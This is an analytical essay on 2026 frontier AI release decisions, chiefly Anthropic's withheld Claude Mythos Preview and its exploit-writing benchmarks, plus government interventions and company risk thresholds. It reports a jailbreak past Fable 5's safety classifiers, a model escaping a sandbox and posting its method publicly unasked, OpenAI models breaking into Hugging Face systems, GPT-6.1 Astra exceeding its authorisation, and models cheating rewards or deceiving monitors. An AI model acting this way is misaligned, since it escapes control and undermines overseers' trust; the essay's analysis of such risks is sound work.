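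Ajeya Cotra of METR was more positive about the metric than Tenobrus was. She called it a natural one to track and base limits on under many possible schemes for pacing development, and hoped other companies would publish their figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while and backed common limits.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have answered by 30 November, when Mowshowitz called on both to publish their losses. He would accept figures that outsiders can't compare between companies, because at first he cares most about the trend within each company's own models. According to him, Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative metric. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains equivalent figures,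 though he says he has no inside knowledge. Calvin wants Anthropic to release them whether or not it thinks loss is a good basis for limits.

Anthropic may have had a legal reason for its silence. It had recently sold shares to the public, and until 14 December it was in a quiet period, when securities law restricts what a company may say. Mowshowitz explains that if Anthropic published its loss figures now, investors could ask why they were missing from its registration document and challenge every choice behind them. The registration document says that the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

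## Claude Mythos Preview: an untrained ability and a withheld model

Anthropic's preference for capability tests fits its best-known release decision. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that had turned out to be very good at breaking into software, and said it would not make the model generally available. It limited access to cybersecurity work by selected companies and open-source developers who maintain important software. Anthropic calls this arrangement Project Glasswing, and The Decoder counts eleven organisations in it.

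Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cybersecurity abilities. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic reported the untrained ability and restricted the model in the same announcement, so we can check how closely the two were connected.

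Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about. Older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic's main comparison between Mythos Preview and its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, uses the web browser Firefox. In a two-week project with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser. Anthropic then asked it to write exploits for the flaws it had reported. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29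 other attempts.

The benchmark version of this test has 250 trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so 181 successes would be a rate of 72%. In each trial the model receives crashes from 50 categories, starts from one of them, and has to copy a secret file that ordinary web code can't reach. The test leaves out several defences, including the browser's process sandbox, which confines code from web pages, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a normally protected browser.

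Anthropic also grades the worst crash a model can cause in about a thousand open-source projects. Tier 1 is a basic crash and tier 5 is complete control of what the program does next. With one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached tiers 3 and 4 a handful of times and tier 5 ten times.

The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025,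 Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than the industrial control systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

Users did not need much security expertise to get exploits from the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

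Outsiders could check only part of this in April. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but it withheld the details because more than 99% were still unpatched. It published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of documents so that anyone can later confirm that Anthropic already had them. Until a document is released, outsiders cannot learn its contents from the hash. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89%.

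### Whether the jump was sudden

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published in May, gives more detailed comparisons on two new academic benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities that a program can check. ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws and requires a complete exploit within two hours. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and ExploitBench's creators verified the transcripts. CyberGym, an older benchmark, only tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description.

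| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Flaws reproduced, out of 1,507 | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated network attack | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Open-source projects | Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| ExploitGym | Complete exploits of the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox | Working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, apparently in 250 attempts |
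| ExploitBench | Flaws that led to full control of V8, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

The gains are moderate in the first three rows, where easier or partial results count, and very large in the last three, where only a complete exploit counts. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern, because an exploit needs many things to go right.

If all 32 steps of the simulated network attack are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure, an average of 16 completed steps means that the model gets each step right 95.3% of the time, and an average of 22 means 97.6%. The chance of finishing the attack then rises from 22% to 46%. Both models finished less often than this, so the steps are probably not equally hard, but the calculation shows that halving the error rate per step can greatly increase the number of complete attacks.

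Ten runs per model is also a small sample. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and three of the twenty succeeded, all three successes would come from a given model about 11% of the time. The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger, but it shows a smaller difference.

All-or-nothing scoring explains less of the Firefox result. If "several hundred" attempts means 300, Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.7% of the time. If an exploit has ten equally hard and independent steps, going from 0.7% to 72% overall means going from 61% to 97% on each step, which is still a big improvement for one generation of models.

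The design of the Firefox test exaggerated the improvement in another way. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Once a model can exploit either flaw, it can succeed in nearly every trial, so the 181 exploits are closer to one or two achievements repeated many times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better when Anthropic removed the two flaws. Anthropic tentatively suggests that Sonnet had identified them as promising but failed to exploit them. Mythos Preview still beat the older models in the version without these flaws, and it exploited four different flaws across both versions, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

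ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, but the results still show a gap. All the models could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the next stage, gaining some control inside V8's internal sandbox. Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably escape that sandbox, which it did for more than half the flaws. Cheng and colleagues call this step a "capability cliff". Successive models had been getting further, but the last stages before full control came with a single model.

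Exploit writing improved sharply between the two releases, and finding flaws improved more gradually. This doesn't establish an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense, which requires comparing smaller and larger models trained in the same way. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in the model's general capability to advances by its human researchers, so those gains did not come from scale alone.

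### Whether anyone saw it coming

Anthropic had given general warnings. When it released Opus 4.6, it said it had written the previous autumn that AI's effect on cybersecurity was at an inflection point and that progress could become quite fast. In March 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic said the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long.

The March statement is poor evidence that the jump was predictable, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. The autumn warning was a real forecast, but it was about the general pace of progress and included no estimate of when a model would start to write exploits reliably.

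The two exploits by Opus 4.6 were a more specific warning because they showed that the model already had some of the ability, much as Hu and colleagues' repeated attempts did for very small models. But nobody could have calculated from a single success rate below 1% whether the next model would reach 5% or 72%.

Longer trends pointed toward stronger hacking ability. The AI Security Institute says the best models could barely do beginner-level hacking tasks two years earlier. Cheng and colleagues also measure how much simulated money models can steal through flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But the updated test has only 12 contracts, so one valuable contract can change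 the total a lot.

METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 for Opus 4.6, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measure says that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, 12 hours would become about 18 in two months, roughly the time between the two models' announcements. The result is therefore consistent with the trend, but it doesn't rule out a much larger jump, because METR's tasks could not have shown one.

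The same researcher warns that a 16-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for 16 hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, thought people had overreacted. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he describes many alarmed posts after METR published the figure, including one in which the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph.

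The model scored above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's researchers calculated that the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where they split the two periods. They acknowledge that the error bars are large, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely. According to ClawdBytes (2026), a site that summarised Marcus's criticisms, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's public scale and found that Mythos Preview was on the same trend as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

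Both results could be right, because one is relative to Anthropic's earlier models and the other to the whole industry. Neither is much evidence about exploits, because a jump in one ability may barely change an index that averages many benchmarks.

### What "not explicitly trained" means

Anthropic's statement fits only the weak sense of "untrained ability" that Rogers and Luccioni describe, because the training data evidently contained relevant text. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that others had already published. They also say the components of its exploits are well understood, even where the combinations are new.

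Anthropic tested the model on zero-days because a flaw that nobody had reported can't have been in the training text as a known vulnerability, so finding it requires more than recalling a description. The model could still have learned the general method from text about other flaws.

Training a model to program also teaches it much of what an attacker needs to know. A programmer who repairs a memory error has to work out how the program reached a state it should never be in, and someone writing an exploit starts from the same understanding. The word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement does not rule out extensive training on related tasks, and only Anthropic knows how much there was. If the statement is accurate, it still matters to other developers, because any company that trains a model to write and repair code may get one that can also attack code.

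### Smaller models and the same flaws

Several critics thought the announcement exaggerated how new the ability was. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, objected that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off, that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, described the rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark as solid incremental progress.

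Marcus is right that the Firefox test lacked a sandbox, which Anthropic had itself disclosed. But Carlini and colleagues report that in one case Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes, and ExploitBench left V8's internal sandbox on. However, external testers found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Newport's figures match those Anthropic gives for CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce flaws. They are good evidence that progress at reproducing flaws was incremental, but not that progress at writing exploits was.

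ClawdBytes also cites Marcus's argument that much of the gain came from tools such as code interpreters and test programs, not from a larger model. Tools do matter, but when models were tested with the same set-up on ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview gained full control, so tools alone can't explain the difference. The only other model on the public scoreboard to gain full control did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, using its developer's private set-up.

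The most detailed challenge came from the security company AISLE. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested whether cheap models could find flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving eight models the piece of code that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. One model recovered the full chain of errors behind a subtler 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and another recovered part of the chain.

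Fort concludes that finding flaws depends more on the system around a model than on the model itself. He also found that the models' rankings changed from task to task. The model that fully explained the OpenBSD flaw failed a simple exercise in recognising safe code, while a smaller one passed. For flaws like the one in FreeBSD, his results are good evidence that smaller models can also recognise a flaw in the right piece of code.

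However, finding the right piece of code is much of the work. Fort selected the code in advance and explained where its input came from, and he hinted at the kind of arithmetic error in his prompt for the OpenBSD flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a whole project and asked it to find a vulnerability. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and also found several dozen other problems. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

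False alarms are a further problem. After a reader raised the issue, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. In a project with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that always spotted the flaw but also flagged two thirds of the safe functions would produce 666 false reports. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks less suspicious than code that recently had a flaw. Fort accepts the problem and considers it a reason to build a good checking system around the model.

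The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave open and frontier models, including Opus 4.6, tools and the files that contained the two flaws, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed to the right function. AISLE later said that its own system had narrowed the search and found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This shows that Mythos Preview missed some flaws and that a good system can find them without it. AISLE and Semgrep sell security software, so, like Anthropic, they have a commercial interest in the answer.

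Results on other software differ widely. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model a marketing stunt. Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, compared with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Mozilla didn't detail how severe the 271 were, and the comparison doesn't show how much effort went into each search.

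No small model in these replications wrote exploits like Mythos Preview's. Fort asked the cheap models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but he didn't have them build or run anything. None proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get round a limit on space. He accepts that models like Mythos Preview may be ahead in this kind of creative engineering, though he expects the gap to narrow if other models get tools. The sceptics have a good case that the ability to find flaws was already widespread, but the ability to exploit them changed more.

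### Anthropic's reason for withholding the model

Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its cybersecurity skills. Cheng and colleagues name its ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons. They were most concerned that it could turn vulnerabilities into working components and combine those into complete attacks.

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first if developers release them carelessly. Cheng and colleagues expected similar models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to repair important software before then. Anthropic also wanted time to develop safeguards that block dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model. It released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

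This reasoning rests on the model's measured ability to write exploits. Attackers could have done just as much with the model if Anthropic had deliberately trained it to write exploits and had predicted the result exactly. The ability's quick arrival also mattered, since defenders had had little time to prepare, but only because tests had shown that the model had the ability.

Uncertainty about what the model might do played a larger part in an earlier decision about its use inside Anthropic. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours testing a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. Some problems appeared later. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a restricted computer and send a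 message to the researcher. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Keeping the model from the public does not prevent incidents like this inside the company.

No existing rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and the automation of AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic states that its decision to limit access did not come from that policy.

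## Release decisions since GPT-2 and the rules behind them

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because tests had shown what it could do. Companies and governments have restricted other models because they expected harm that nobody had measured, or because of how a model behaved. A restriction based on a test result can be judged by that result, however the ability arose. Unpredictability matters much more when the reason is expected harm, because the decision then depends on how well people can foresee what a model will do. The table sorts eight other cases by the reason the developer, the government or employees gave.

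| Model | Restriction | Stated reason | Kind of reason | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Small version first, then staged release | Deceptive or abusive text at scale | Feared misuse | Full weights public since November 2019 |
| GPT-Rosalind (April 2026) | Vetted access | Biological misuse | Feared misuse | Vetted access, worldwide since September 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | US ban on access by foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to suspend both models | National security, apparently a way round the safeguards | Feared misuse | Fable 5 public again since 1 July; Mythos 5 for approved organisations |
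| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | About 20 companies at first, at the US government's request | Security concerns | Feared misuse | Generally available, with the strongest version in paid plans |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers | Ability to attack well-protected systems | Measured ability | In paid plans, with limits on cyber tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | No public release | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised task | Conduct | Unreleased in late September |
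| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Vetted cybersecurity experts | Misuse by hackers | Demonstrated ability, with few published details | Restricted at the start of October |
| Unnamed Anthropic and OpenAI models (November 2026) | Internal use | Loss of control over very capable models | Conduct, according to unnamed employees | Unreleased in November |

Several of the public explanations rely on uncertainty about what a model or its users might do, but none relies on an ability having appeared suddenly.

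### Expected misuse: GPT-2 and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, in February 2019. The company published a version with 117 million parameters but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale.

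OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-2 wrote well. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable. But OpenAI presented no measurement of whether the model would make a spam or disinformation campaign cheaper or more persuasive. It listed misuses it could imagine and added that there might be "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, although OpenAI had not trained it on those tasks. It was far worse at them than specialised systems. OpenAI withheld the model because it was worried about fluent writing, not because of these other abilities. Fluency is an expected result of training on next-word prediction.

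In May 2019 OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and gave selected researchers the two larger versions. In August it released a version about half the size of the full model to the public. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version and how soon others could build an equivalent. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as good as the 345-million-parameter one. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools allow.

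The delay gave researchers time to test some of the fears. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, the average was 6.07 for the medium version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. The number of parameters roughly doubled at each step, but the second doubling raised the average less than a third as much as the first. OpenAI cited this small final gain when it released the full model in November.

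Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI nevertheless reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for using it that way. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

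That is some evidence that the original fears were exaggerated, since smaller versions had been public for months. It is weaker evidence about the largest version, which few people had been able to use. OpenAI says it kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release, even though other developers had released larger models by November.

OpenAI deliberately built GPT-Rosalind's abilities for research in biology and drug discovery. In April 2026, it offered access to approved business customers in the United States. OpenAI requires each organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved users (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

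OpenAI published GPT-Rosalind's results on useful research tasks. The model beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of laboratory research skills. In a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of ten submissions from the model ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what an RNA sequence does. Counting only the best of ten overstates the model's usefulness unless users can also tell which submission is best.

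These results don't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI gave biological misuse as a general reason for its safeguards, but TIME magazine found it unclear why the company had restricted this particular model, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that vetted access lets the company provide more capable systems sooner while managing the risk.

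It is hard to give a more precise reason in biology. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told TIME that one can test a cyber threat by checking whether a model can break into existing systems. Biological work has many slow steps, and it is less clear whether public access would lead to harm. On 11 September OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide but kept the vetting.

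### Two interventions by the US government

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards restricted certain uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

Fable 5's protection depended partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that wording that got slightly past them would probably get help only with something low-risk. A method of getting past safeguards is called a jailbreak. It can be narrow, working only for a particular kind of request, or universal, opening up a wide range of dangerous help.

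On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood the cause to be a suspected jailbreak.

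Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

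If these tests are right, the Amazon report showed a gap in the safeguards but no dangerous ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and officials may have had information they did not share. They may also have feared that one successful jailbreak pointed to worse ones. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, which is evidence against worse jailbreaks but doesn't rule them out. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the problem a "safety issue" that he hoped Anthropic would fix (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

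The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of government-approved US organisations.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google then began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. Their proposal has four criteria:

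- how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find the technique.

The first criterion measures marginal risk. The Amazon technique would score low on it if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could already do the same work. With a common score, governments and developers would at least argue about the same quantities before suspending a model.

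The second intervention came before the public launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners while officials developed a way to test new models. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies received access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

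OpenAI had shown officials the models' capabilities before they made their request. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, High for cybersecurity, one level below its top rating. But officials were still designing their own tests when they made the request, and the public explanation did not include any result that GPT-5.6 had to achieve before wider release.

OpenAI complied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers", TechCentral reports. OpenAI later made GPT-5.6 generally available. Free users now get Luna, the version designed for speed and low cost, while Sol requires a paid plan.

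### Measured abilities: GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra has a much clearer connection to tests. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

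In August, while tests were still under way, OpenAI wrote that Astra's early results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Because of this uncertainty, it slowed the release to improve its safeguards and do more testing. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It based the restrictions that followed on the completed tests.

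Astra became available two days later, but only a small group of testers received its strongest cyber functions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but refuses to write exploits. The article reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview had exploited about 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym. The set-ups may have differed, but a gap this large is good evidence that Astra was at least as strong as Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

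The safeguards can also interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may ask a user to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation, checkpoint encryption and monitoring of the model's tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These measures address theft of the model and harm during development.

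On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts. It described the model as a leader at finding and fixing software flaws, and said early testers had used it to find a serious flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, argued in a statement quoted by Arab News that capabilities at this level require "a phased approach".

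The hospital flaw is evidence of a real ability, but one discovery gives little idea of how often the model succeeds. The discovery also shows only that the model can find flaws, which AISLE's experiments suggest cheap models with good tools can often do too. A success rate at writing exploits would make a stronger case for restriction. Google planned to gather feedback from the testers before a wider release and voluntarily gave the US government early access.

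### Conduct: GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased models

A model can be unsafe to release even if it has no new dangerous ability. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorization". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also criticised how the model reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

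Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. For example, a model asked to repair a program might find that it lacks permission to open a file. Stopping at once respects the limit but may leave a solvable task unfinished, while looking for another way to open the file creates a security problem.

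Capability tests usually measure whether a model can complete a task. A model may score higher by breaking the rules, so testers have to check how it completed the task. Misconduct is also more dangerous in a more capable model. During the summer, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A weaker model with the same tendency might have tried and failed.

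Axios reported in November that many employees considered unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI too powerful to release safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, and its main concern was also the models' conduct. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* summarises two worries: reinforcement learning may teach models to get rewards by cheating, and the most advanced models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people who monitor them.

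Some sources thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Business Today reported a proposal to offer the models only through products for businesses, science and mathematics. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

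These accounts come from unnamed employees and include no test results, so they are weak evidence about what the models can do, but they show that the two companies were debating limits on training as well as on release. Researchers had warned about cheating and concealment for years, so neither was a complete surprise. OpenAI could not have predicted from better forecasts of benchmark scores whether GPT-6.1 Astra would follow its instructions.

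### Company thresholds and what triggers a test

The main AI companies have policies that link safeguards to capability thresholds for severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Many promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) criticise the companies for setting these thresholds without real external accountability and argue that governments, universities and civil society should help set them.

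A threshold defined by ability requires no theory of how ability grows with scale. It works equally well whether the ability came from a larger model, better data or a different reward. But the company has to include the dangerous ability on its list of things to test for, and test at the right time. Under these policies, companies deal with unexpected abilities mainly by acting before an ability has been proved and by repeating the tests.

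Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards when they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 standard, which protects against universal jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026 with Astra, whose early test results provided some evidence that it had crossed a threshold. Adding safeguards under uncertainty makes sense when tests are slow or inconclusive, but almost any model would qualify if no positive evidence were required.

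Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Google also uses a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may be near one of these levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it brought forward its work on safeguards.

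An alert gives useful warning only if ability grows gradually between tests. Suppose a company sets its alert at a 20% success rate and its critical level at 50%. A series of models that score 10%, 25% and 40% would trigger the alert in time. In Anthropic's Firefox exploit test, the success rate rose from under 1% to 72% between two models, which would have crossed both levels at once. A company can reduce this problem by basing the alert on partial progress, such as the number of steps completed in a simulated attack, a measure on which the same two models differed much less.

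Companies also have to decide how often to test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in post-training and elicitation. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better training methods. If a new method needs half as much computation for the same result, using it counts as doubling the compute. Under its 2024 framework, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

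Relying on these intervals means assuming that a model won't become dangerous within one, a mild form of the belief that ability grows predictably with scale. The evidence for a safe interval is thin. LaMDA's arithmetic score rose between two models that differed about fivefold in compute, and Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning forecasts worked only for models with up to about four times the compute. The time limits matter at least as much, because they cover new prompts and tools that require no pretraining.

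Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, it promised designated US agencies early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The agencies can test the model and its safeguards before broad release. What counts as a material advance is a matter of judgment, so this commitment is more flexible than a fixed multiple of compute but harder for outsiders to check.

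The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it, and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. This last trigger is the most direct response to unpredicted abilities, but it works only if a test reveals them first. At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring and containment work to all stages of training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

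None of these measures covers a danger missing from the company's list. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, but did so outside its formal policy, and GPT-6.1 Astra's trouble with authorisation concerned its conduct. Both companies could still act because they kept the models on their own servers and were willing to do more than their thresholds required. A policy that permits this is better prepared for surprises than its list of thresholds suggests, but the protection then depends on the judgement of the company's leaders.

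### The European compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds an absolute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will.

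The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any risks serious enough to affect society as a whole and report serious incidents. Crossing the threshold does not by itself restrict access, but the Commission can require further measures and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

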